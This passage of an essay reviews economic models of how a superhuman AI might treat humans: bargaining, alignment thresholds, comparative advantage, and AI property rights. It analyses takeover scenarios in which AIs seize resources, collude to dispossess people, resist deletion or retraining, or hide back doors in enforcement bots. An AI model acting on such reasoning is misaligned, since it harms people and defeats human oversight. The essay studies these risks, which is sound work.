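The first AI could try to avoid this by giving the second AI the goal of handing over whatever it seizes. Gans replies that the second AI could never be sure it had seized enough, so it might go on accumulating power when it should have switched itself off. A more serious difficulty, which Gans acknowledges, is that an AI would not run this risk if it could improve itself directly and be certain of keeping its original goal. An AI that delegated the work to exact copies of itself might also avoid the risk, since by Gans's definition a control problem arises only between agents with different interests. In *AI and the paperclip problem* (2018), Gans wrote that the greater risk is that a person deliberately builds an AI to acquire power and it succeeds.

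Thompson mentions Gans's argument but considers the harder case, in which the AI can control its sub-agents. If AI systems were already far more powerful than humans, their reluctance to become powerful would no longer protect anyone.

### What a patient owner would protect

In the cases where the AI is too strong to punish, it restrains itself for the sake of output, so people benefit only so far as better treatment makes them produce more. Thompson accepts this and says his third case also covers enslavement. A patient AI would give its slaves food, healthcare and education if that increased what it could extract over time, and it would avoid torture insofar as torture reduced their output. He concludes that self-interest would shield people from "gratuitous cruelty". The AI would still have a reason to be cruel when cruelty raised output, and it would have no self-interested reason to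 care for people too old or too ill to work again, unless neglecting them made others work less hard.

Olson compared his stationary bandit to a rancher who makes sure his cattle have water and protection, not to a wolf that preys on elk. The cattle are better off with the rancher than with the wolf. But a rancher also decides how many cattle to keep and when to slaughter them.

Thompson suggests that an AI might go further and limit its own power, with a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, because people invest more when they expect to keep the proceeds. Rulers have sometimes done this. Such a limit would give people something closer to a claim, but nobody could enforce it, so they could rely on it only as long as the AI benefited from keeping it.

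### How many safeguards have to fail

Thompson concludes that people face the worst outcome, total confiscation, only if three conditions hold at once: they cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is too impatient to care about future output.

Thompson's model supports this for punishment, which is enough to deter theft if people can carry it out without losing too much themselves. The model doesn't support it for exit, where the condition for restraint contains δ, so an impatient AI takes everything in the first period even though people can leave. They then flee to a rival, which Thompson assumes will take less from them. This helps those who survive the first theft, but only if they can move, and they can't take mines or farmland with them. Leeson notes that a boycott can work when the weaker side is mobile and the stronger side is not. Software can move more easily than a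 town can, so people are closer to the position of his villagers.

Patience can restrain the AI only while *T* is larger than *s*, which depends on how well the AI could manage without human producers. Thompson sets *s* low because people stop producing or leave. If machines could work the mines after the AI had seized them, *s* would include whatever the machines produced. With *S* at 100 and *T* at 40, raising *s* from 10 to 25 raises the discount factor needed for restraint from 0.67 to 0.8. At an *s* of 40 the AI would need a discount factor of 1, and above 40 even a patient AI would take everything, even if people were free to leave. Thompson expects comparative advantage to keep human work worth having, but his inequality also requires that the AI could get more by taxing people than by replacing them.

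## When AI no longer needs humans

Thompson's patient ruler spares people because taxing them brings in more than replacing them would. Whether that stays true depends on how much an AI could produce without them. Mohseni's bargaining model is built around *independence* (θ), the share of its full output that an AI can produce without humans. It ranges from 0, where the AI can produce nothing without people, to 1, where people add nothing to its output.

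### The model

The model has one unit of resources, which stands for all the land, energy and materials there are. Humans get a share *x* of it and the AI gets 1 − *x*. The human payoff is

1 − e⁻ˢˣ,

where *s* is the productivity of resources in human hands (it has nothing to do with the *s* in Thompson's condition). The payoff rises steeply at first and then flattens, so the first slice of land matters much more to people than the last. Before AI, humans had everything and *s* was 1, which gives a payoff of 1 − e⁻¹, or about 0.632. AI raises *s*, for instance through better crops and medicines, so people can do as well as before with less. Mohseni writes the share that leaves them exactly as well off as before AI as *x*ₕ. With this curve it equals 1/*s*. At *s* = 10, a tenth of all resources gives people what the whole used to give them.

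Capability, κ (kappa), is how much of its own goal the AI achieves per unit of resources. The AI reaches full productivity only if humans get at least a minimum share *x̄*, enough to sustain their labour, institutions and infrastructure. Its output is κ(1 − *x*) when the human share *x* is at least *x̄*, and θκ(1 − *x*) when *x* is smaller. Alignment, α (alpha), is the weight the AI puts on the human payoff, like *a* in the reservoir example, and 1 − α is the weight it puts on its own output.

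### What exchange can secure

Suppose α is zero, so the AI gives people resources only to keep them productive. If it takes everything, it produces θκ. If it leaves humans a share *x* that is at least *x̄*, it produces κ(1 − *x*), which is more only when *x* is below 1 − θ. Humans do better than before AI only when *x* is above *x*ₕ. Mohseni's Proposition 1 puts these together: a division that benefits both sides exists exactly when

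θ < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x*ₕ).

With *s* = 10 and *x̄* no larger than 0.1, the limit is θ = 0.9. Take an AI with κ = 100. If θ is 0.8, it produces 80 alone and 85 if it leaves humans 15% of the resources, so both sides can gain. If θ is 0.95, it produces 95 alone but only 90 if it leaves humans the 10% they need. Multiplying κ by a million doesn't change which option gives the AI more, because κ scales both outputs equally. Lowering *s* to 2 reduces the limit to θ = 0.5, because people then need half of all resources.

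So greater capability threatens this kind of exchange only if it makes the AI more independent. Mohseni explicitly assumes that it does. He thinks AI would stop depending on humans if it could do all human work and robots could run the whole supply chain for computing. Bengio and colleagues note that until robots are as dexterous and common as people, even a rogue AI would rely on human industry for its energy and hardware. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have modelled an economy in which new tasks for people keep appearing. If that continued, θ might never reach 1.

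Even when a mutually beneficial division exists, the two sides may not settle on it. Mohseni divides the gains with a version of the Nash rule that gives more weight to the side with more bargaining power, meaning advantages such as patience and speed. Proposition 2 concerns an AI that does not care about humans but would rather pay them the minimum share than work without them. As its bargaining power approaches the maximum, the human payoff approaches

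max(*d*, 1 − e⁻ˢˣ̄),

where *d* is the human disagreement point. Let *s* be 10 and *x̄* be 0.05. The minimum share is then worth 0.393 to people. If a breakdown would cost them half of what they had before AI, *d* is 0.316, so they accept 0.393, which is 62% of their old level. This is true even at θ = 0, when the AI could make nothing at all without them. They could ruin it by refusing to work, but they would be worse off themselves.

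Bargaining power can therefore hurt people long before the AI can do without them. In an illustrative path that Mohseni gives, capability, independence and bargaining power all rise while *s* stays at 3. The limit on independence is then two thirds, but humans fall below their old level when θ is only about 0.34. He also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of values. A mutually beneficial division existed in 62.3% of them, and uncaring AIs agreed to one in 36.8%. He warns that these percentages reflect the ranges he chose and are not probabilities. Competition among AIs for human partners would raise the human share, but never above 1 − θ, because no AI would bid more than human cooperation is worth to it.

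### Comparative advantage

Many economists would object that people can always find something useful to do, however good machines become. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith accepts that AI may someday beat humans at every task but argues that most people might still have well-paid work. About two years later he reposted the piece with clarifications, because most readers thought he was promising this outcome when he only thought it possible.

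His argument is about *opportunity cost*, the value of the best alternative one gives up by doing something. Suppose an AI using a certain amount of computing power can do a one-hour medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's is worth $200. If the same computing power could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, using it for the appointment would waste $1,000. The human doctor has nothing so valuable to give up, so it makes sense for her to see the patient. Economists say she has a *comparative advantage* in medicine, meaning she gives up less than the AI does by practising it. Everyone has a comparative advantage in something, even people who are worse than the AI at everything.

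Smith doesn't think cheaper computing would undermine this argument, because someone would still have to choose where to use it, and a richer society would have more valuable uses for it. But the argument needs a limit on AI that isn't also a limit on people. He thinks computing power is such a limit, since human brains don't run on chips, but energy isn't, because people need it too. He grants that if owners of AI could turn energy into more computing power without any other bottleneck, starving people to run more AI could be profitable.

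For example, suppose machines can do any human job, energy is the only scarce input, and replacing an hour of human work takes 0.1 kilowatt-hours, including the energy used to build the machine. Employers would then pay a person no more per hour than the price of 0.1 kilowatt-hours. Eight hours of work would buy at most 0.8 kilowatt-hours, but a person's food for the day contains about 2.3. The worker would still have a comparative advantage in something and would earn more by working than by refusing to, but she couldn't live on her wages.

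In Mohseni's terms, comparative advantage establishes that θ is below 1, but people need 1 − θ to be larger than *x*ₕ. If θ is 0.97, humans add 3% to what the AI can produce. If they also need 10% of the resources to live as before, even the best deal an uncaring AI would accept leaves them with about 41% of their old payoff.

Smith answers that computing power has its own bottlenecks. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, a pattern known as Rock's law, while energy prices have changed little over time, so something other than energy must be limiting computing. That is a good reason to doubt the 0.1 kilowatt-hour example as a forecast for the next few years. It's less reassuring if the capability gap is permanent, because a superintelligence would presumably be good at removing bottlenecks in chip-making. Smith now describes his post as a case for laws that stop data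 centres from taking too much of the land and energy people need, and he expects governments to pass them if lives are at stake. But that assumes governments could enforce such laws against the AI's owners or the AI itself. He also assumes that humans own the AI and receive its profits, and he lists losing that ownership among his worries.

The theory of comparative advantage also leaves out force. David Ricardo, who worked it out in the early nineteenth century, compared two countries that trade with the same two countries staying at home. In his comparison, a country that refuses to trade keeps its land and its people. A ruler who had conquered both countries would still want each to specialise in what it was relatively good at, but we couldn't work out from Ricardo's theory how much food he would leave for the people in either one.

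### Horses and mitochondria

Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but according to Smith this did not save them, because they competed with motor vehicles for scarce urban land and for the human time needed to look after them. Mohseni cites historical data showing that the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles had replaced them.

Mohseni takes a second case from biology. Mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, descend from bacteria that came to live inside other cells. Most of their genes moved into the host cell's nucleus, which put the host in control of them, but this very unequal partnership seems to have kept both going. The microbe *Monocercomonoides*, however, acquired another way to do what it had needed its mitochondrion for, and then lost the mitochondrion altogether.

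These cases support only the narrow claim that a weaker partner which survives because the stronger one needs it may disappear when the need ends. They are poor evidence about how likely this is for humans. Horses could not own land, hire lawyers or anticipate being replaced by tractors, and nobody had to bargain with them. They also had no part in designing their owners' motives, whereas people have some chance to shape an AI's. The microbe lost its mitochondrion because evolution stopped preserving it, not because anyone decided to get rid of it. And many horses are still alive because people enjoy riding them or are fond of them, a form of protection that does not depend on usefulness.

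Bengio and colleagues think AI is more like an invasive species than a predator, since developers are explicitly designing AI systems to do what people now do. A predator, they write, cannot hunt its prey to extinction, because it needs the prey to survive. But when an invader has large structural advantages, the native species tends to end up in a diminished role, if it survives at all.

The first comparison slightly overstates how much restraint predators show. Wolves don't spare deer so they can hunt them next year; when deer become scarce, some wolves starve. A predator with plenty of other food can wipe out a species it also eats, and Mohseni's model would lead us to expect the same of an AI with high independence. The comparison with invasive species is better, but how well it fits depends on how much AI systems and people need the same resources. AI systems would compete with people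 for land and electricity. They wouldn't compete for food, but they also wouldn't need to keep farmland fertile.

### The power to do damage

People who add nothing to an AI's output would still have leverage if they could damage it. The peace between nuclear states that Bengio and colleagues described rests on this kind of leverage. They also note that large imbalances of power between human groups have generally gone badly for the weaker group. The second part of Proposition 1 gives the size of the threat people would need.

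Let γ be the share of the AI's full potential output that humans could destroy if talks failed. An AI that doesn't care about humans will leave them better off than before only if *x*ₕ is below 1 − θ + γ. When the AI is fully independent of humans (θ = 1), this condition becomes *x*ₕ < γ. If *s* = 10, humans must then be able to destroy more than a tenth of the AI's full potential output to end up better off.

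Suppose people can destroy 20 units of output, for example by cutting cables. If the AI has κ = 100, then γ is 0.2, and the threat is large enough to keep people protected. If κ = 1,000, the same sabotage gives a γ of only 0.02. The AI would then give up at most 2% of the resources to avoid it, and 2% is worth 0.181 to people, less than a third of what they had before AI. To stay protected, people would have to be able to destroy ten times as much whenever the AI became ten times as capable.

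Even if people could make an AI pay them by threatening sabotage, they would still be in danger. An AI that paid them only for that reason would be better off if they didn't exist, so unlike an AI that still needed their work, it would always have a reason to look for a way to disarm them.

### How much alignment would be enough

If people can neither help the AI nor hurt it, then in Mohseni's model only the AI's own concern for them can keep them as well off as before. Proposition 3 says how strong that concern must be when θ = 1. To leave humans the share *x*ₕ, the AI gives up κ*x*ₕ of its own output, and in return humans receive 0.632. The exchange is worth making only if α × 0.632 exceeds (1 − α) × κ*x*ₕ, so α must be at least

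κ*x*ₕ / (κ*x*ₕ + 0.632).

With *x*ₕ = 0.1, this is about 0.61 at κ = 10, 0.94 at κ = 100 and 0.99 at κ = 1,000. A more capable AI gives up more of what it wants when it leaves people the same tenth, so it has to care about them more to do so.

This minimum applies however the bargaining goes. An AI with all the bargaining power must care even more, because it decides about each slice of resources separately and stops giving when the next slice is worth more to it than to people. The threshold is then κ/(κ + *u*′), where *u*′ is the rate at which the human payoff rises at *x*ₕ. For Mohseni's curve, *u*′ is *s*/e, or about 3.68 when *s* is 10.

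The table compares two assumptions about *s*. In one it stays at 10 while κ grows, and in the other it grows as fast as κ.

| κ | Minimum α if *s* stays at 10 | Same, AI has all the bargaining power | Minimum α if *s* = κ | Same, AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

If *s* keeps pace with κ, the share people need shrinks exactly as fast as the value of each unit to the AI grows, so the requirement never rises.

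As in the reservoir example, these values of α mean little apart from the units chosen. Measuring the human payoff in units a hundred times smaller would change people's old level from 0.632 to 63.2 and the required α at κ = 100 and *s* = 10 from 0.94 to 0.14, but the AI would behave in the same way. In any fixed units, the required α still approaches 1 as κ grows and *s* stays fixed, and I take this trend to be the real content of Proposition 3.

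The trend relies on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. An AI with an *insatiable goal* can always use more resources to further it, so anything left to humans counts as a loss. A goal of making a million paperclips and no more would not be insatiable. The premise also holds that as the AI becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes worth more to it compared with what that unit is worth to people. Mohseni reran his 16,384 cases assuming that the value of the AI's goal doesn't grow with its capability. Among cases in which independence, bargaining power and the human cost of conflict were all high, the median requirement fell from 0.984 to 0.511. None of these cases needed an α of 0.9 or more, though most still needed the AI to have some care for people. Near-perfect alignment is therefore required only for some kinds of goal.

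### Would people be too cheap to bother taking from?

Mohseni agrees that growth lowers the requirement, as the right-hand side of the table shows. An economy a thousand times larger could support everyone alive today on a tiny fraction of its output. But an AI with an insatiable goal, no need for humans and no concern for them might not leave them even that, because it would lose something on every unit it gave up, however small. Mohseni also doubts that *s* can keep up with κ for ever. People need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts they need only so far, while an open-ended goal can use any amount.

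The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky also argued, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), that a superintelligence wouldn't leave Earth its sunlight merely because the amount is small. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, so a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose almost no energy. Yudkowsky compared this with asking a man who has $170 billion for $77, about the same fraction of his fortune. The man can easily afford it, but he won't hand over the money just because somebody points this out. Comparative advantage wouldn't protect Earth either, because Earth would have to do something more valuable with its sunlight than the superintelligence could.

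The comparison seems to me a good reply to people who think a superintelligence would leave us sunlight just because it would give up so little, but it is weaker as a prediction about AI. Giving $77 to everyone on Earth would cost a billionaire more than $600 billion, so he has a reason to refuse that the superintelligence may lack. People would also be asking to keep light they already have, and many of us who ignore requests for money would still hesitate to take the same amount from a stranger. Rich people also do give to charity, though they choose the causes.

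By Mohseni's formula, a little concern for people could achieve a lot here. Suppose people needed only the sunlight Earth receives now, and an AI controlled the Sun's whole output. If κ were 1,000, the AI would leave people that light as long as α was at least about one part in a million. If κ were one billion, the required α would be back to roughly a half. At α = 0, the AI would take the light in either case.

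An AI that started on Earth would need land, metals and power stations there before it could build anything around the Sun. During that period, what people need would be a large fraction of everything within its reach, so sparing them would mean giving up a lot. People would have to survive that period to benefit from the later one, when sparing them would take only a small fraction of the AI's resources.

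### Whether it would leave people alone

Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, argues that as people lose influence, AI systems can harm them more easily but have less reason to. Hunter-gatherers, for example, hardly ever get in the way of what modern city-dwellers want, so hardly anyone has a reason to think about them. If hunter-gatherers controlled the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies might have a reason to fight them. On this view, AI systems would have the most reason to remove humans while humans were still in charge.

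Barnett's argument works better against the fear that AI systems would kill people for being dangerous than against the fear of neglect. He acknowledges that people destroy wild animals by clearing forests, without any hostility toward the animals. He gives three reasons why humans would fare better. Humans can talk, plan and make agreements, so they are easier to accommodate. AI systems might adopt norms against harming less capable agents, because each of them could one day be less capable than its successors. And humans might enhance themselves enough to stay relevant.

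If the first reason holds, an AI would give up less by sparing people, but it would still need some motive to give up even that much. The second would provide a motive if AI systems expected to be overtaken and thought such a norm would then protect them. The third is effectively a claim that the gap isn't permanent.

In the comments on Barnett's post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that AI systems which cared nothing for humans could all gain by jointly taking everything humans own. Barnett had relied on the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that rational parties can usually find a bargain both prefer to war. Byrnes accepted that such a bargain would exist but thought its terms would get steadily worse for people as the AI systems stood to lose less from war. In the end, the systems might offer a painless death to people who didn't resist, and this would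 still count as better for both sides than fighting. Proposition 2 has the same implication for people whom the AI no longer needs to pay. If what they would have after a breakdown falls towards zero, so does what bargaining guarantees them.

Barnett answered that the economy is positive-sum, so people would probably still be better off than if AI had never existed, perhaps with something like a comfortable retirement. He admitted he hadn't fully defended this. But economic growth doesn't determine who gets the gains, as the fishing village found.

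Mohseni agrees with Barnett that if an AI could get everything it wanted without affecting anything people have, people would be no worse off when talks failed, even if they had no leverage and the AI didn't care about them. Mohseni and Barnett disagree about how likely that is. An AI could make people poorer without starting a war by outbidding them for land and energy, and an AI with an insatiable goal would want to.

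Mohseni also accepts that an AI with a satiable goal would give up little by satisfying people who care only about consumption. But many people also want to be able to correct the AI when it does something they object to, so he extends the model to cover them. Let *c* be the weight people put on this control, ρ (rho) the chance that they use full control to correct the AI, and *g* how much the AI values its goal at the agreed division, on a scale from 0 to 1. If no amount of consumption can make up for losing all control, an AI with all the bargaining power leaves people better off than before only if α is at least ρ*g*/(ρ*g* + *c*).

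Capability doesn't appear in this formula, so the required α stays the same however powerful the AI becomes. It rises if people would correct the AI more often, because each correction sets back the AI's own goals. With *c* = 0.3 and *g* = 1, the required α is 0.25 if people would correct the AI 10% of the time and 0.67 if they would do so 60% of the time.

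## Whether law among AI systems would cover humans too

An AI that needed nothing from people might still need other AI systems to trade with, and it would want law to settle disputes with them without fighting. In "Prefer Law To Values", a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argued that humans could live safely under the same law. He disagreed with a workshop of experts who thought it very important for future robots to have the right values. People forced to emigrate, he wrote, would look for a country where they could prosper without much fear of theft or violence, rather than choose one by how its citizens answer a survey about values.

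Hanson compared living alongside vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have little work to offer, so they mostly need neighbours who respect their property. If robots kept the peace with humans using the same law they used among themselves, humans could live comfortably on their savings in a world they no longer ran. Their protection would then depend more on enforceable legal rights than on the robots' goodwill.

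But Hanson assumed that one law would cover both humans and AIs, and a peer agreement among AI systems might protect only its members' property. One reader also objected that a market like this could exist only if many AIs competed with each other, because a single dominant power would cheat.

### The fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AI systems could have a selfish reason to keep humans under the law's protection. He proposes letting AIs earn wages, own property and make contracts, so that they come to depend on the property system. If a group of them then seized everything humans own, each AI might fear that its own property would be taken next. Even an AI that kept all its property would find less to buy, because others would stop working and investing.

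Assadi asks why the rest of the United States doesn't take Alaska's wealth, which he puts at about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would win a war. He thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview with the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan, he supports this with the Bolsheviks' confiscations after 1917. Industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40%, and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60%. War caused some of that collapse. The Bolsheviks also threatened nearly every owner, so the example is better evidence about general insecurity than about a government that robs only one group.

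Assadi's argument still applies when humans produce nothing, a case in which Thompson's model no longer protects them. Assadi imagines weak A-type AIs, stronger B-types and still stronger C-types. If the B-types and C-types dispossessed humans for being obsolete, the A-types would foresee the same happening to them, and so would any B-type that expected better models to replace it.

In a hypothetical case, an AI owns 100 units of wealth and could seize the 1 unit that humans own. If the seizure raises its risk of losing everything from zero to 2%, it can expect to end up with 98% of 101 units, or about 99. That is less than the 100 it already has, so it refrains. If the risk rises to only 0.1%, it can expect about 100.9 units, so it seizes the unit. In general, the AI breaks even when the added risk equals the humans' share of the combined wealth, which here is just under 1%.

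This is encouraging for the distant future. If humans owned a ten-thousandth of the combined wealth, a 0.01-point rise in risk would be enough to deter the AI. But an AI that owned 1 unit when humans owned 99 would hold back only if it expected to lose everything with a probability of at least 99%. At that early stage humans could presumably still defend themselves. The most dangerous period might come in between, when humans still owned half of everything but could no longer protect it. (The sum leaves out the general fall in output, which would give the AI another reason to hold back.)

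### Repeated trade instead of one battle

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein (2026) also want AIs to have property rights, but for a different reason. They start from present law, under which an AI belongs to whoever made it. The owner may delete or retrain it, and an AI whose goals differ from the owner's therefore has a reason to resist. In their model, each side can either ignore the other or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

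| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI ignores humans | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side holds back, attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000. If the other side attacks, attacking back brings 1,000 instead of nothing. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off.

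Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening the AI with legal penalties wouldn't help, because it already expects humans to shut it down. A right not to be deleted would help a little, but it would benefit the AI only by making humans worse off, so the AI would doubt that humans would keep honouring it. A contract in which both sides promised not to attack would be worthless too, since a successful attacker would leave no court to sue in.

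Courts can enforce small contracts, though. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it could use as it liked. It would need the right to make contracts, keep what it earned, and sue anyone who deliberately damaged it. In the model, each such deal gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 deals each side has 5,001, more than it could get from a surprise attack, so neither has a reason to attack a partner that will keep trading.

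Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, saying that it would generally just mean more rounds of trade. But with steep enough discounting, no number of rounds would be enough. If the discount factor per round is δ, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At 0.999, it is worth only 3,000. How patient the AI must be depends on how often the two sides trade. A δ of 0.9994 equals a yearly discount factor of about 0.80 if they trade daily, which a patient AI could easily meet, but if they trade once a year the yearly factor is 0.9994 itself, which would require extraordinary patience.

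Peace also depends on what each side expects the other to do. An agent facing an attacker gets nothing if it trades and 1,000 if it attacks, so mutual attack remains an equilibrium even after AIs have gained these rights. Suppose that trade is worth 6,000 in total and each side thinks the other will trade with probability *p*. Trading is then worth 6,000*p* and attacking is worth 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*), so trading is better only if *p* is above one half. If trade were worth 14,000, the threshold would fall to one tenth. Salib and Goldstein suggest that law can help by giving both sides a common expectation to coordinate on.

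There is some evidence that trade favours peace among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded have less religious conflict today, and a randomised trial in which Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in both studies were roughly equal in ability.

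Salib and Goldstein don't intend their model for AIs that could reliably overpower humanity, which they call "high-power" and set aside as "too strong to do much about". Such systems might not need anything from humans or risk anything by attacking them. Salib and Goldstein think an AI much cleverer than people could still fall outside this category while it wanted human work, but they accept that their argument fails once humans have nothing to offer. They would also deny AIs any right to improve themselves, to copy themselves without oversight or to keep their abilities private, because a sudden jump in power could destroy the incentive to trade. So their proposal might make the period before a permanent capability gap safer, but it offers little to people living after the gap has formed.

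Assadi's argument is meant to hold in that case too, but only if there are many AIs that cannot act as one. Salib and Goldstein treat AIs as a single player, and think it plausible that copies of the first human-level system would behave like one. If an AI's only peers were copies of itself with the same goals, it would have no reason to fear that they would rob it.

### Where the line would fall

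People have cleared much of the forest that orangutans lived in, and landowners don't seem to have felt any less secure as a result. Everyone knows that property law covers people and not apes, so landowners have no reason to see the apes' losses as a threat to their own property. AI systems might similarly have laws that cover themselves and not humans.

In the AXRP interview, Filan suggested that the AIs could exclude anyone who did no useful work and include everyone who did some, even those who did less than others. Assadi replied that the A-type AIs would one day be useless too, but would still own what they had saved. A rule that takes everything from those who do no useful work is bad for anyone who might later become useless.

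This is a good reply as long as AIs expect to become obsolete. Filan pointed out that designers could make AIs easy to upgrade, in which case an old AI might never have to retire. Assadi asked why people couldn't be upgraded as well, perhaps as digital copies of human brains. People might be, but the brain didn't evolve to be upgraded, and if the upgrades worked well enough, AI's advantage in power wouldn't be permanent.

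The most capable AIs might also have no reason to fear being robbed next. Assadi thinks they would still worry about weaker AIs refusing to work for them. If the top AIs did 60% of all work and robbed humans, the weaker AIs doing the rest might strike or demand higher wages. Filan answered that the top AIs could take over the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves, which no human conqueror can do. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs could destroy their own computers first, and that small models might always be the cheapest way to do simple work. Whether any of this would deter the top AIs depends on how well they could guard the hardware, which neither man claimed to know.

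Filan's hardest case was that people still kill pigs, though by Assadi's reasoning they should stop so that stronger AIs won't learn to treat people the same way. Assadi gave several reasons why humans would be different. Animals don't themselves follow a rule against killing. They also can't understand an offer. If ants could understand wages, people could hire them to clean pipes, an example Assadi takes from the researcher Katja Grace. And most people have never thought about how an AI might treat them, while AIs will certainly know that newer AIs are coming.

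The last reason seems the strongest to me, but Filan had a partial answer to it. His impression was that people who work on AI risk, who do expect more powerful successors, are more often vegetarian than the general public, though most of them still eat meat. One person's diet is unlikely to change how an AI behaves later, but an AI deciding whether to join in robbing humans might think its own choice would make just as little difference.

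Human history suggests that fear of being the next victim spreads mainly among people who resemble the earlier ones. Assadi discusses the removal of the Cherokee under President Andrew Jackson. Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy had encouraged tribes to take up modern farming so that they would need less land and the United States could have the rest. Many Cherokee did so, and the government expelled them anyway. Assadi calls the expulsion irrational even from a selfish point of view, because other tribes stopped trusting American promises and costly wars followed. But white Americans went on buying and selling land with confidence, including land taken from the Cherokee. Slaveholders in the American South likewise relied on property law for generations while that law treated other people as property.

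In the illustration, the risk rises by 2 percentage points if the other AIs think humans lost their property for being obsolete, because any AI could become obsolete too. It rises by only 0.1 points if they think humans lost it for being human, because that reason doesn't apply to AIs.

Assadi doubts that AIs would see "AIs against humans" as the obvious division. If many kinds of AI joined the economy gradually, he expects companies and alliances to include both humans and AIs, and most possible divisions between groups don't lead to war. He adds that denying AIs any rights would make this division much more obvious to them, and notes that slave revolts have often ended in massacres of free people. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers on Overcoming Bias, Hanson similarly wanted people and robots to live intermingled, so that natural alliances would include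 some of each, and to use the same institutions for disputes within and between the two groups.

These measures would make it harder to single humans out, at least for a while. But in a company where AIs did all the work, humans would only be shareholders, and the AIs might find it easy to imagine the company without them.

Even if AIs saw that robbing humans was a bad idea, one of them might do it anyway. Filan supposed that each AI had a 0.5% chance of seizing some human property. If 200 AIs decided independently, the chance that at least one would do it would be about 63%. The others would then have less reason to hold back, because trust would already be damaged. Assadi granted that this was somewhat concerning. He hoped that AIs would police each other, as the United States should have policed the settlers who moved onto Cherokee land.

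### Agreements humans could not join

AIs that could verify each other's intentions might not need to include humans in their legal system. They could agree to take everything humans own and assure one another that they would not then take from each other. On Assadi's account, property rights exist to solve coordination problems, so the better AIs became at solving those problems in other ways, the less they would lose by violating humans' property rights.

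Assadi thinks AIs would still have trouble reaching agreements with each other. Even perfectly rational parties can fail to agree because they hide what they know or cannot bind their future selves. AIs may not be able to prove their intentions by sharing their code, as some writers expect, because neural networks are hard to interpret, even for the systems that run on them. AIs might jointly build a "treaty bot", a separate AI that enforces their agreement, but one party could hide a back door in it, and a less sophisticated party might be unable to inspect it properly.

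These are reasons to expect imperfect coordination among AIs, but to leave humans out, AIs would only need to trust each other enough to make the risk smaller than the gain. In the illustration, this happens when the added risk falls below 1 percentage point. Filan's clearest example of a possible leap in coordination was running an accurate simulation of someone before dealing with them. An AI might need far fewer resources to simulate another AI than to simulate a person. Assadi thought digital copies of people could be simulated too, and that the extra resources needed might be a reason not to employ humans but not a reason to rob them.

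Assadi's main reply is that unequal parties already share one property system. Amazon uses contracts and software that a man selling ice cream on a beach will never understand, but it doesn't take his cart. On this view, people would keep whatever rights they could understand, while AIs made more complicated arrangements among themselves.

The comparison leaves out why the ice cream seller is safe. Amazon doesn't run the police or the courts, and he can vote for the people who do. If AIs ran the police and the courts, he would be relying on one group of AIs to restrain another. Filan also noted that many animals seem to grasp, in some sense, the idea of not being killed, and people don't grant them even that protection.

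The colonisation of Tasmania is the clearest case Assadi knows of total dispossession benefiting the colonisers. Europeans killed many Aboriginal Tasmanians in the early nineteenth century and sent most of the survivors to a penal colony. He attributes this to the enormous gap in technology and to the lack of any shared legal system or Tasmanian authority to negotiate with. He accepts that the gap between AIs and humans may one day be as large, but hopes that the two will have lived under one property system for a long time by then. That depends heavily on how fast AI improves.

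If one AI rapidly outgrew the whole economy, it would have no peers to alarm and no need to buy anything from anyone. Assadi thinks this could happen through a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own software faster and faster. In a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, the outcome depends on how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if that number is above one and slows down if it is below one. Assadi thinks the recent figure for AI is about as likely to be above one as below. But computing power and outside data have also been growing, and they would stay nearly fixed during an explosion, so he puts the chance of an explosion at 5 to 10%. He made that estimate before METR tentatively found, in autumn 2026, that AI was already responsible for most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic.

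In the AXRP interview, Assadi estimated the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10% if AIs got property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. These are personal judgments, and he works for Mechanize, which sells training environments to leading AI developers.

### Secure titles and shrinking shares

Even if AIs fully respected human property, humans could still end up with very little of what they wanted. In Overcoming Bias, Hanson listed being outbid by richer neighbours as a reasonable fear. He noted that the problem gets worse the more the neighbours resemble us, because people who prefer mountains don't bid up the price of a sea view. He thought modest savings would be enough to survive on, given high interest rates and secure property rights.

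Suppose all wealth earns 10% a year, and humans and AIs each begin with half of it. Humans spend half their income and save the rest, so their wealth grows by 5% a year. AIs reinvest everything, so theirs grows by 10%. After 50 years humans own about 9% of the total, and after 100 years a little under 1%. By then they are also about 130 times richer than when they started. If the price of manufactured goods hasn't changed, they can buy about 130 times as many. But if the price of land has risen in step with total wealth, their wealth buys only about 2% as much land as it did at the start.

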